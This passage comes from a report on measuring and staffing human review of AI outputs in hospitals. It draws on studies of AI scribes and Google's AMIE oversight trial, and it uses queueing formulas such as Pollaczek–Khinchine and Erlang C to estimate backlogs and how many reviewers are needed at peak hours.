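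Edit logs record what the reviewer changed. The main difficulty, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, is that reviewers may make few edits either because the draft was accurate or because they did not look hard enough. Recording review time alongside the edits helps a little. If a reviewer accepts a two-page summary unchanged after eight seconds, they did not read it. If they accept it unchanged after three minutes, only an independent second review can determine which explanation is right. Edit counts can also make a good tool look bad, because many edits concern style, as when a clinician rewrites every note in a preferred format.

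Before-and-after comparisons need a control group, because note-writing times drift for reasons unrelated to AI. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per note, while physicians without the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same period. The reduction was 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) larger for scribe users.

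A control group does not help much if clinicians pick the easy cases for the AI. At Stanford, physicians chose when to use the scribe and did so in 18% of visits, which involved younger and less seriously ill patients. Adjustment reduced the raw difference from 81 seconds to 72.6, but no adjustment can fully account for a physician's hunch that the next patient will be simple. Preiksaitis and colleagues also found little difference in unrelated tasks, such as entering orders, which makes it less likely that easier cases explain the whole saving.

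Data cleaning can create or remove a result. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report on 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin who started using an AI scribe in three waves, in random order. Converting log times to a standard eight-hour day produced some absurdly large values. After the team dropped the top 3% of observations, the fall in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant. The fall in time on notes remained after a similar trim, at 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes a day. A hospital should set its rule for outliers before it looks at the results.

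Measurements also go out of date. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor controls the scribe and can change it without notice, so the tool in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. Their team tests the usage figures for sudden shifts on a rolling two-week basis, and the same method would suit a checking desk.

### Time saved on notes, messages and images

Better-designed studies tend to find smaller time savings on notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, is among the strongest tests. It assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Compared with the control group, time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, though the 1.7% could easily be chance. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third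 of their visits, so the saving in those visits may well have been larger. They also reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial did not measure the rework caused by any that they missed. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports the researchers' caution that one academic centre over a short period may not represent other practices.

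For draft replies to patients, the Dutch study described earlier found almost no difference in total time, but clinicians may still find the work easier. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) includes a five-week study of 162 US physicians who received drafts from GPT-4. Their average task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3. However, the study had no control group, 30% of the physicians did not answer the follow-up survey, and physicians used only about a fifth of the drafts.

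Imaging studies differ on whether AI saves radiologists time. The X-ray drafts in the 12-hospital study saved them 29 seconds a report, but at a German hospital the reading time for prostate MRI scans rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes after radiologists began using software that marks suspicious areas. The German study, also in Gong and colleagues' review, covered 91 cases and found no significant change in workload. The radiologists' diagnoses improved, so the extra time may have been worthwhile, but a hospital that had planned for faster reading would have had too few radiologists.

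Staffing models often rest on the opposite assumption. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) takes it as "operational reality" that confirming an AI's answer is faster than diagnosing independently. This is plausible for a text consultation, but the prostate scans show that it can be badly wrong, so a manager should time both tasks locally before entering the times in such a model.

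Gong and colleagues' review is the broadest evidence on how hard the work feels. It covers 21 studies and 2,885 health professionals in seven countries, and pools studies that used validated questionnaires. Most used the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Clinicians using AI scribes reported clearly less time pressure and effort. Mental demand and documentation time also fell on average, but the margins of error were wide enough to include an increase. Each of these four results rests on only two studies.

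Other tools did less well. A sepsis alert in a children's emergency department raised the average workload score from 43 to 57, while a decision aid for treating children halved mental demand in a simulation. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence that scribes lower workload as moderate, and the certainty of the evidence for imaging and decision support as very low. The moderate rating seems generous, since most of the scribe studies had no control group and recruited volunteers who were keen to try the tool. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of verification burden, so the review can't separate the effort of checking from the effort saved by typing less.

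### Google's guardrailed AMIE study

AMIE is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations with patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested a version that takes the patient's history by text chat but must not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each reply for such advice before it goes out. When the chat ends, the system writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads and edits both when convenient, rather than supervising the chat live, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

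The researchers chose the medical conditions, and a laboratory that prepares simulated clinical exams wrote 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Trained actors played each patient three times: once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like the AI, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote the same kinds of documents. Twenty experienced physicians then checked all the cases without knowing who had taken each history, and other physicians rated the results.

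Checking the AI's work took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations came from an earlier study, not from a parallel group in this one, so differences between the two studies may account for some of the time saved. Checking the AI's cases took slightly longer than checking the human clinicians' cases, and Vedadi and colleagues think this was because the AI's notes were wordier. In interviews, seven of the checking physicians described the editing as mentally demanding.

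The physician's edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 56 of the 60 AI scenarios (93.3%), and in 13 of those 56 they made it worse. Edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other group. In 43.3% of cases, raters judged that the physician had not edited the AI's patient message appropriately.

One explanation is that the AI left less to fix. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios before any physician saw it, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. When the drafted diagnosis is usually right, most changes to it can only be neutral or harmful. The checking physicians also had no training in the task, and the raters may have disagreed with them about what makes a good note. Stutz and Harris (2025) mention in Google's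 own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, that only one rater scored each case, although raters had often disagreed in earlier studies.

The physicians' review was still useful. They consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, improved its recommendations for follow-up, and often added a missing referral to more urgent care. Such a referral matters a great deal to the patient but hardly changes a score for diagnostic quality. The result does suggest that asking physicians to re-diagnose every case is a poor use of review time when the AI system is strong, and that focusing the check on urgency, follow-up and invented facts might achieve more in less time.

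Under the total-time rule, the 40% saving is an upper limit. In 4 of the 60 AI cases, the physician did not send the message. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average time per case would rise from 60% to about 67% of a consultation, and the saving would fall to about 33%. Any rework from errors the physician missed would reduce the saving further, but a simulation with actors cannot measure this because no patient returns for more care.

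### From calm conditions to the peak

Most of these results come from calm conditions. The physicians who checked AMIE's cases had no patients waiting, and the staff who tried the breast-surgery summaries were preparing for scheduled appointments. The Los Angeles and Wisconsin trials took place in outpatient clinics. Stanford's emergency department is the closest to a peak setting, but Preiksaitis and colleagues excluded the resuscitation area and all cases handed over between physicians. They also did not report results by level of crowding.

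A busy reviewer may work faster without losing quality, for example by skipping stylistic edits, or may read less. Interruptions lengthen some checks, and rework from the morning's errors may arrive during the afternoon rush. A review time measured on a quiet day or in a published trial therefore may not hold at the peak. Hospitals should measure the busiest hours separately, check a separate sample of accepted outputs for errors, and compare similar cases, since the mix of cases may also change.

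The spread of review times is especially important at peak demand, because reviews with the same average time can miss different numbers of errors. At its peak, the example desk has 5 minutes of reviewer time for each of its 180 outputs. On the invented error curve above, spending 5 minutes on every output lets about 6 errors escape. The reviewers could instead spend the full 6 minutes on 150 outputs and approve the other 30 unread. The average would still be 5 minutes and the queue would clear just as fast, but about 10 errors would escape if all the outputs were equally risky.

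## Calculating the backlog at peak hours

A hospital that has timed its checks can estimate how long outputs will wait for them. The calculation depends on whether the reviewers can keep up. Even if they can, a queue sometimes forms because several outputs arrive close together or one check runs long. When outputs arrive faster than reviewers can check them, simple arithmetic gives the size of the queue. The example desk needs one calculation for its normal hours and the other for its three-hour peak.

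### Waits under a steady load

The simplest case is a single reviewer who takes an average of 6 minutes per check and receives 8 outputs an hour, which is a fifth of the example desk's normal load. Utilisation is 80%, so the reviewer is idle for 12 minutes of every hour. Outputs still wait, and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

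Here ρ is utilisation. The squared variation, c², shows how uneven the review times are. To find it, divide their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical check falls from the average) by the average, then square the result. If the standard deviation is 3 minutes, the terms are:

- Congestion, ρ/(1 − ρ): 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- Variability, (1 + c²)/2: c² is (3/6)² = 0.25, so this term is 0.625. It would be 0.5 if every check took exactly 6 minutes.
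- Average review time: 6 minutes.

The average wait is 4 × 0.625 × 6 = 15 minutes, and by Little's law an average of two outputs are waiting.

The formula follows from adding the two parts of a new output's average wait, W. The first is the time left on the check in progress, which averages 3 minutes, counting zero when the reviewer is idle. The second is the time needed to check everything already in the queue. By Little's law, the queue holds on average the arrival rate times W, and each output in it takes 6 minutes, so this part is 8/60 × W × 6 = 0.8W. Therefore W = 3 + 0.8W, which gives W = 15 minutes.

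The 3 minutes depend on how much review times vary. Outputs that arrive at random are more likely to land in a long check than a short one because long checks take up more of the hour. If every check took 6 minutes, an output that found the reviewer busy would wait an average of 3 minutes for the current check to end. With the same average review time but a standard deviation of 3 minutes, it waits 3.75 minutes. The reviewer is busy 80% of the time, so the average across all outputs is 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 minutes. A few very long checks can therefore lengthen the average wait a lot, even if they hardly change the average review time.

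The same equation explains why waits climb so steeply near full utilisation. Solving it means dividing by 1 − ρ, the share of time the reviewer is free, and that share shrinks towards zero as the work increases:

| Outputs per hour | Utilisation | Congestion term | Average wait, standard deviation 3 minutes | Average wait, standard deviation 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
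| 8 | 80% | 4 | 15 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 34 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 71 minutes | 114 minutes |
| 9.8 | 98% | 49 | 184 minutes | 294 minutes |

Increasing the load from 5 to 8 outputs an hour adds 11 minutes to the wait in the fourth column, while increasing it from 9 to 9.8 adds two and a half hours.

Linda Green, in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a chapter on queues in healthcare, calls the point where delays begin to rise sharply with utilisation the "elbow". It comes at a lower utilisation when arrivals or review times vary more. It comes at a higher utilisation in larger systems, so a big reading room can run busier than a small one before delays climb. Green also warns that managers tend to see high utilisation as a sign of productivity. A manager may be pleased to have a lone reviewer at 95% even though results take over an hour.

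Reviewers catch up in the gaps when nothing is waiting. MIT's *Spatially Distributed Queues And The M/G/1 Queueing System*, a textbook chapter, shows that the average busy stretch between gaps equals the average review time divided by 1 − ρ. For the reviewer above, that is 30 minutes at 80% utilisation and two hours at 95%, while the average gap shrinks only from 7.5 minutes to 6.3.

Small changes in review time matter just as much near capacity. Suppose the reviewer with 9 outputs an hour starts taking 6.5 minutes per check. Utilisation rises from 90% to 97.5%, and if review times vary as much as before relative to their average, the wait rises from 34 minutes to 158. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* models one possible cause of such a slowdown, in which physicians worried about liability make their own diagnosis, which takes longer than simply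 confirming the AI's answer.

Shortening the average check usually helps more than making checks more uniform. In the MIT chapter's example, an ambulance takes an average of 13.5 minutes per call and receives 3 calls an hour, and callers wait an average of 16.1 minutes. Cutting the average call time by 20% reduces the wait to 7.8 minutes, while cutting the standard deviation by 20% reduces it only to about 15.4. But the ambulance's call times were already fairly uniform, with a squared coefficient of variation of about 0.15. If it were 1.25, cutting the average would shorten the wait by about 41% and cutting the standard deviation would shorten it by about 20%, so managers have more to gain from dealing with the longest cases when the work is uneven.

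### Irregular arrivals

The formula assumes that outputs arrive one at a time, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. Green reports that researchers have found these assumptions a good fit for unscheduled arrivals at emergency departments, intensive care units and obstetrics units. They probably also fit AI outputs that closely follow those arrivals, such as flags on emergency scans. They don't fit software that releases a clinic's draft notes in one batch at the end of the session.

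A quick way to test whether outputs arrive at random is to compare the variance of half-hour arrival counts with their mean, using counts from many days and from hours when the average rate is steady. For random arrivals the two are about equal, so at 40 outputs an hour, the half-hour counts should average 20 and have a variance near 20. A variance of 60 means that outputs are bunching.

In the 1960s the mathematician John Kingman extended the formula to irregular arrivals. His approximation replaces the 1 in the variability term with the squared variation of the gaps between arrivals:

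average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c²ₐ + c²)/2 × average review time

Random arrivals have c²ₐ = 1, which gives the earlier formula. If batches raise c²ₐ to 4 for the reviewer at 80% utilisation, the wait rises from 15 minutes to 4 × (4 + 0.25)/2 × 6 = 51 minutes, although the reviewer receives the same number of outputs and checks them at the same speed. If outputs came at nearly even intervals, with c²ₐ = 0.25, the wait would be 6 minutes. Releasing drafts as they finish, instead of in batches, may therefore shorten waits without extra staff. The approximation is most accurate near full utilisation, where a manager is most likely to need it.

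### When AI lowers the average time but lengthens the wait

AI assistance can change both the average time per task and how much that time varies. Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to account for both effects. In their numerical example, a task done by hand takes an average of 1 hour, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10, so most tasks take roughly the same time. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and in 15% of cases an error escapes and causes an average of about 2.3 hours of rework. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the squared coefficient of variation rises to 1.25.

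At 0.5 tasks an hour, the manual team is at 50% utilisation and the wait is 1 × 1.10/2 × 1 = 0.55 hours. The AI-assisted team is at 42.5%, and its wait is 0.425/0.575 × 2.25/2 × 0.85 = 0.71 hours. The same calculation at higher loads gives:

| Tasks per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 1.75 hours | 1.75 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |

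Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI saves staff time and makes tasks wait longer, which Bartolucci and Vivo call the "variance wedge". Above that point the manual team is so close to full that a 15% cut in average time outweighs the extra variability. AI shortens the wait whenever

(1 + c²_AI)/(1 + c²_hand) < (t_hand/t_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI)/(1 − ρ_hand)

where t is the average human time per task and ρ the utilisation each method would produce. The left side is how much more uneven the AI-assisted work is, and the right side is how much unevenness the queue can absorb. In the example the left side is always 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at 0.5 tasks an hour, so AI lengthens the wait, and 3.25 at 0.9, so AI shortens it. For a hospital with peaks this is fairly good news, since the tool would do its harm in quiet hours, when waits are short anyway.

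The harm in quiet hours may also be smaller than it appears in the table. A patient or ward cares about the total time until a task is finished, including the work itself. At 0.5 tasks an hour, that total is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with AI. In the model, the team also does any rework immediately, so one bad draft blocks everything behind it for nearly three hours. In a hospital, the rework is more likely to come back days later as a separate job. If it came back at random times, the crossover would be near 0.52 tasks an hour instead of 0.76 with the same numbers, and the two waits would be nearly equal at 0.5.

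Still, the mechanism is sound, and it shows why a hospital needs to record rare bad cases. Suppose that every check at a desk takes exactly 6 minutes and that 3% of outputs cause 30 minutes of rework. The squared variation is then 0.55. If one output in a thousand also causes five hours of rework, perhaps because a wrong diagnosis has spread through several documents, the average time rises by only 0.3 minutes, but the squared variation rises to 2.2. A hospital that followed 500 outputs would have about a 60% chance of seeing no such case. Bartolucci and Vivo say this variation is the hardest quantity in their model to estimate.

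Their model has other simplifications that matter in a hospital. It treats the whole team as one reviewer working at the team's combined speed. For the example desk in normal hours, that reviewer takes 1.2 minutes per check, and with the same relative spread in review times the wait is 4 × 0.625 × 1.2 = 3 minutes. The real wait would be somewhat shorter, because the model makes a second output queue even when four of the five reviewers would be free. Staffing decisions need the formula for several reviewers, which corrects this. The model also has no separate queue for senior staff, although AI may save junior doctors time while sending more work to the consultant who signs.

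The model assumes that all tasks are alike, so the wait is shortest when either all of them or none of them go through the AI. Bartolucci and Vivo say that this stops being true once tasks differ. Clinical tasks do differ, so a hospital could reasonably use AI for routine discharge letters and write the complicated ones by hand. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and no clinical data have tested the crossover, so a hospital should put its own times into the inequality instead of relying on 0.76.

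### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

For a team that can't keep up by hand, Bartolucci and Vivo give the minimum share of tasks that AI must handle to bring utilisation below 100%:

minimum AI share = (arrival rate × t_hand − capacity) / (arrival rate × (t_hand − t_AI))

The numerator is the excess work, and the denominator is the work saved if every task went through the AI. Capacity is the human working time available per hour, and t_AI includes rework. If t_AI is no lower than t_hand, AI can't help. A share above 100% means the work would exceed capacity even if every task went through the AI.

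In the earlier example, writing a document by hand took 8 minutes, and checking the AI's version took 6.9 minutes including rework. The desk's five reviewers supply 300 minutes of work an hour. At the normal rate of 40 documents an hour, writing them all by hand takes 320 minutes, 20 more than the desk has. AI saves 1.1 minutes per document, so the desk can keep up if it uses AI for at least 20/(40 × 1.1) = 45% of documents, or about 18 of the 40. At the peak rate of 60 an hour, the work takes 414 minutes even if the desk uses AI for every document, so a backlog builds.

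Sending just over the minimum share of tasks through the AI leaves utilisation barely under 100%, so waits are still very long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example at 1.1 tasks an hour, the manual team is overloaded and the minimum share is 61%. Sending every task through the AI lowers utilisation to 93.5% and keeps the queue from growing without limit, but the average wait is still nearly 14 hours.

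### The backlog from a temporary overload

The steady-load formulas stop working at the example desk's peak. At 120% utilisation, the congestion term is 1.2/(1 − 1.2) = −6, which gives a negative wait. In MIT lecture notes, Wu (2023) calls the long-run averages of such a system "meaningless" because the queue never settles. The backlog still has a definite size, though, because the peak ends after three hours. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) found that steady-load methods can be applied to each short period separately when services last 5 to 10 minutes and the system is rarely overloaded, but "fail badly" in a real overload.

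For a real overload they recommend treating outputs like water flowing into a tank at one rate and out at another, and ignoring chance at first. Engineers call this a fluid model. At the example desk, 60 outputs flow in each hour of the peak and 50 flow out. Afterwards 40 flow in and 50 still flow out:

| | Arrivals | Checks finished | Backlog at the end of the hour | Wait for an output arriving then |
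|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, hour 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| Peak, hour 2 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 24 minutes |
| Peak, hour 3 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 36 minutes |
| Recovery, hour 1 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 24 minutes |
| Recovery, hour 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| Recovery, hour 3 | 40 | 50 | 0 | None |

The last output to arrive during the peak has 30 others ahead of it. The desk checks 50 an hour, so that output waits 30/50 of an hour, or 36 minutes, before its own 6-minute check begins. After the peak, the desk can check only 10 more outputs an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another three hours. Over the six hours, 300 outputs arrive and wait an average of 18 minutes. Of these, 120 arrive after the peak but still have to wait because of the backlog.

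The general rules are short:

- Backlog at the end of the peak = (peak arrival rate − capacity) × length of the peak.
- Longest wait = that backlog / capacity.
- Recovery time = that backlog / (capacity − normal arrival rate).

Managers are most likely to underestimate the recovery time. If normal arrivals were 45 an hour instead of 40, the backlog would still be 30 outputs but would take six hours to clear. With normal arrivals at 40 an hour, a six-hour peak would leave a backlog of 60 outputs, which would also take six hours to clear. Doubling the peak from three hours to six would therefore quadruple the total time outputs spend waiting.

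Real arrivals don't come at a flat rate, so the calculation is better done hour by hour from the hospital's own counts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors are costly, uses this rule:

next backlog = the larger of 0 and (backlog + new work − capacity)

The backlog cannot fall below zero, so reviewing time that goes unused in one hour is lost. Suppose the same 180 outputs arrive as 40, 65 and 75 in successive hours instead of 60 each hour. The reviewers can check 50 an hour, so they lose 10 checks in the first hour. The backlog is then 15 after the second hour and 40 after the third, compared with 30 if arrivals were even, and the last output waits 48 minutes.

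*Flow-by-Flow* counts work in minutes instead of items, which is safer if cases are harder at the peak. Suppose checks at the peak take 7 minutes instead of 6. The 180 outputs then need 1,260 minutes of work, and the five reviewers supply 900. The remaining 360 minutes of work take all five another 72 minutes, so one extra minute per check doubles the longest wait.

The queue is longest some time after arrivals peak. Whitt (2018), in *Time-Varying Queues*, explains that a backlog keeps growing until the arrival rate falls back to capacity, and that the queue empties later still. If capacity is 50 an hour and arrivals exceed it from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m., with a peak at 11.30, the backlog is largest at 1 p.m. At noon it is growing more slowly but still growing, so that is too early for a manager to send a helper away.

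Green and colleagues worked through a large example from a financial call centre, where calls also took an average of 6 minutes. They assumed that 180 staff could handle 1,800 calls an hour and that no caller hung up. Calls arrived faster than that from 7.30 a.m. to 2.30 p.m. The longest wait was about 42 minutes, at around 2 p.m., and the queue emptied at 5 p.m., give or take half an hour.

The fluid model leaves out chance, so the half-hour margin is added afterwards to account for it. During the overload, arrivals and completed checks vary randomly around their averages, and the variance of the backlog is roughly the number of arrivals plus the number of completed checks. For the example desk, the variance is 180 + 150 = 330, which gives a standard deviation of about 18 outputs. On about one day in twenty, the backlog at the end of the peak would exceed 60 outputs, and the last output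 would wait more than 70 minutes. This assumes very uneven review times. With the 3-minute standard deviation used earlier, that backlog threshold falls to about 54 outputs.

The Technion teaching notes *The "Fluid View", or Flow Models* (2005) recommend fluid models for queues that form at the same time on most days and vary little relative to their size. A call centre with 180 staff fits that description better than a desk of five. The desk's average backlog is still useful for planning, but a manager who promises everyone a result within 36 minutes will break that promise on many days.

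Chance affects the backlog most when arrivals and capacity are about equal, as they would be at the peak if the reviewers sped up to 5 minutes per check. The fluid model would then predict no backlog, but about a dozen outputs would probably be waiting after three hours. Near 100% utilization, neither calculation is reliable alone, and a simulation using the hospital's own arrival and review times is a better guide.

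Callers giving up limits the queue at a call centre, but a checking desk mostly lacks this limit. In the fluid model of Green and colleagues, when 60 calls arrive an hour and there is capacity for 50, about one caller in six hangs up and the queue stops growing. A draft report stays on the list until someone deals with it. The nearest equivalent to hanging up is a reviewer approving the draft unread, which Bartolucci and Vivo expect to happen more often as queues lengthen. Delays can also add work. Bartolucci and Vivo note that customers who wait too long may call again or try another channel. Similarly, a patient who has had no answer by the afternoon may well send a second message, for which the software will write a second draft.

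The three-hour recovery holds only if someone else does the rework. If the same five reviewers did it, each output would take 6.9 minutes instead of 6. Normal hours would then use 276 of the desk's 300 minutes, leaving 24 spare minutes an hour instead of 60. The peak would add 3 × (414 − 300) = 342 minutes of unfinished work. With normal arrivals and staffing, clearing it at 24 minutes an hour would take more than 14 hours, so the backlog from a peak ending at 1 p.m. would last until after 3 a.m.

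## Deciding how many reviewers are needed, and when

The example desk's 5 reviewers fall behind at the peak because there is enough work to keep 6 busy. A sixth reviewer would still leave the desk no slack. How many more than 6 it needs depends on how long the hospital lets an output wait.

### The Erlang C formula

The Erlang C formula gives the share of outputs that wait when several reviewers share one queue. Like the formula for one reviewer, it assumes that outputs arrive at random at a steady average rate. It also assumes that any reviewer can check any output and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short, a few are very long, and the standard deviation equals the average.

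With an offered load of a and s reviewers:

share of outputs that wait = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(s−1)/(s − 1)!

B = a^s/s! × s/(s − a)

A represents the time when at least one reviewer is free, and B the time when all of them are busy. Both come from comparing how long the desk spends with each number of outputs in hand. Over a long period, the desk goes from three outputs to four as often as it goes from four to three. In normal hours, 40 outputs arrive an hour and each busy reviewer finishes 10 an hour, so for k up to five, the desk spends 4/k times as long with k outputs as with k − 1.

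If the time with no outputs counts as 1, the times with one, two, three and four outputs are 4, 8, 10.67 and 10.67, and all five add up to A = 34.3. The time with five outputs is 8.53. Beyond five, every reviewer is working, so each further output multiplies the time by 4/5. The times with five or more outputs therefore add up to B = 8.53/(1 − 0.8) = 42.7. All five reviewers are busy for 42.7/(34.3 + 42.7) = 55% of the time, and 55% of outputs have to wait.

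The average wait is the share that wait divided by the desk's spare capacity, here 0.55/(50 − 40) hours, or 3.3 minutes. That average includes the outputs that a reviewer picks up at once. The ones that do wait take an average of 6 minutes to reach a reviewer. The same calculation for other numbers of reviewers gives:

| Reviewers | Share that wait, 40 an hour | Average wait, 40 an hour | Share that wait, 60 an hour | Average wait, 60 an hour |
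|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 3.3 minutes | Queue keeps growing | – |
| 6 | 28% | 0.9 minutes | Queue keeps growing | – |
| 7 | 14% | 0.3 minutes | 61% | 3.7 minutes |
| 8 | 6% | 0.1 minutes | 36% | 1.1 minutes |
| 9 | 2% | Under 0.1 minutes | 20% | 0.4 minutes |
| 10 | 1% | Under 0.1 minutes | 10% | 0.2 minutes |

Real review times usually vary less than an exponential distribution implies. Green corrects for this by multiplying the average wait by the variability term from the single-reviewer formula. With the 3-minute standard deviation used earlier, that term is 0.625, so the average wait with five reviewers falls from 3.3 minutes to about 2.1. The rest of this section uses the uncorrected figures, which are conservative.

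### The square-root rule

A manager can get close to these answers without the formula:

reviewers = offered load + β × √(offered load)

The safety margin, β√a, covers chance variation in the number of outputs that need a reviewer at the same moment. If a desk had unlimited reviewers, the number busy at any moment would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average, so an average of 4 busy reviewers would have a standard deviation of √4 = 2. The manager chooses β, which is roughly how many standard deviations of extra demand the desk can absorb before outputs start to wait.

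With β = 1, the example desk needs 4 + 2 = 6 reviewers in normal hours and 6 + 2.4 = 8.4, so 8 or 9, at the peak. Green and colleagues suggest β = 2 to avoid almost all delay, and estimate that about 2% of customers would then wait. The example desk would then need 8 reviewers in normal hours and 11 at the peak, but by Erlang C about 5 or 6% of outputs would still wait. The 2% estimate uses an approximation that Green and colleagues recommend for offered loads of about 5 or more, so a small desk should use the rule for a first guess and then check it with Erlang C.

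The rule can look wasteful because nine reviewers at the peak would be busy only two-thirds of the time, and a finance department might well question paying for the idle time. Hospitals have had the same argument about beds. In Green's worked example, a maternity unit needs 60 beds to keep the chance of a delay below 1%. That leaves it 71.5% full, while officials have often treated 85% as the minimum acceptable occupancy.

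The margin should also allow for demand above the forecast. If 66 outputs an hour arrive at the peak instead of 60, the share that wait with 8 reviewers rises from 36% to 51%, and the average wait doubles to 2.2 minutes. With 9 reviewers, the average wait stays under a minute.

### Staffing that follows the clock

If each check takes 6 minutes, the desk can use Green and colleagues' method of treating each short block of the day separately. For the nine-hour day described earlier, this means 6 reviewers during the six normal hours and 9 during the three peak hours, a total of 63 reviewer-hours.

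If a manager planned from the daily average of about 47 outputs an hour (420 over nine hours), the square-root rule would suggest 7 reviewers all day. That would take 63 reviewer-hours, the same as the schedule that follows demand, but 61% of outputs would wait at the peak, and the average wait over the whole day would be roughly 1.7 minutes instead of 0.7. Staffing for the peak all day would take 81 reviewer-hours.

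Averages can also be misleading within a block. Suppose the 180 peak outputs arrive as 40, 65 and 75 in successive hours, and the hospital sets one staffing level for all three. The manager schedules 9 people for the average of 60 an hour, and in the third hour about half the outputs wait instead of a fifth. Green and colleagues recommend staffing each block for its highest arrival rate. Shorter blocks cost less to staff this way, if contracts allow them.

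The need for reviewers also peaks slightly later than arrivals, because each output occupies a reviewer for the length of its check. The lag is about one average review time when review times vary as Erlang C assumes. A manager can ignore it with 6-minute checks, but with 30-minute tasks, a schedule that ignores it brings people in too early and sends them home too soon. In an example with an average offered load of 100, Green and colleagues found that ignoring the lag left the schedule with up to three people too many as demand rose and three too few as it fell. The lag is much longer at an overloaded desk, as the three-hour recovery in the previous section showed.

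Call centres handle unexpected surges by keeping extra staff on site who are training or doing other work, and moving them to the phones when calls build up. A checking desk could have its extra staff do second reviews, which are used to estimate how many errors get past the first check. These reviews can stop at a minute's notice and resume later.

### Evidence from hospitals

Green and colleagues describe a hospital emergency department that used this kind of schedule for its physicians. It had one to three on duty at a time and set staffing in two-hour blocks. Nobody had timed the physicians' work, so the researchers estimated an average of 30 minutes per patient. They included the lag in their calculations and aimed for 80% of patients to wait no more than an hour.

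The model's staffing levels required more physicians than the hospital had, so the department moved some hours from weekends to weekdays and added 3% to the total. In the same nine months of the following year, the share of patients who left without being seen fell by 23%, even though visits rose by more than 6%. There was no control group, so other changes may have helped, but a large improvement from 3% more hours suggests that the old schedule had put people on duty at the wrong times.

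A limited search of one preprint server found no hospital study that tested how many reviewers AI outputs need, though medical journals may contain one. The closest match, *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, is a theoretical model that applies Erlang C to a platform receiving 50 patients an hour. The platform's cheapest choice is 5 physicians if they take 5 minutes to confirm the AI's advice, and 9 if they take 10 minutes to diagnose independently.

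The saving of four physicians should be treated with caution, because all the inputs are assumptions. By Erlang C, the average wait would also differ, at about 4 minutes with 5 physicians and 11 with 9. More seriously, the model assumes errors in 10% of cases when physicians confirm the AI's advice and in 5% when they diagnose independently. At 50 patients an hour, that is 5 errors an hour instead of 2.5. The model's fast option is rapid confirmation without independent verification, so a hospital that requires such verification should not use its 5-minute figure.

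*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) instead adjusts the workload to fit the staff. The AI refers a case to a person only when it can't settle on a single answer. When reviewers are short, the system tolerates a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases. This can keep the queue stable, but it makes the risk to a patient depend on how many reviewers are working that day. A hospital would do better to decide which cases need a reviewer on safety grounds and then hire enough people to check them.

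### One shared desk or several

Large desks need proportionally less spare capacity than small ones because the safety margin grows only with the square root of the offered load. With β = 1, an offered load of 4 needs a margin of 2 reviewers, or 50%, while an offered load of 100 needs a margin of 10, or 10%.

Merging queues gives small desks the same advantage. If each of the five reviewers at the example desk has a personal list and receives 8 outputs an hour, each works as a single reviewer at 80% utilisation, and the average wait is 24 minutes instead of 3.3 with a shared queue. The work and staff are the same, but one reviewer may sit idle while outputs pile up on a colleague's list.

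The difference is also large at night. If four hospitals each receive 10 outputs an hour, one reviewer per hospital would be at 100% utilisation, so each hospital would need two, or eight in all. A third of the outputs would still wait, and the average wait across all outputs would be 2 minutes. Six reviewers at a single desk serving all four hospitals would cut that average to 0.9 minutes.

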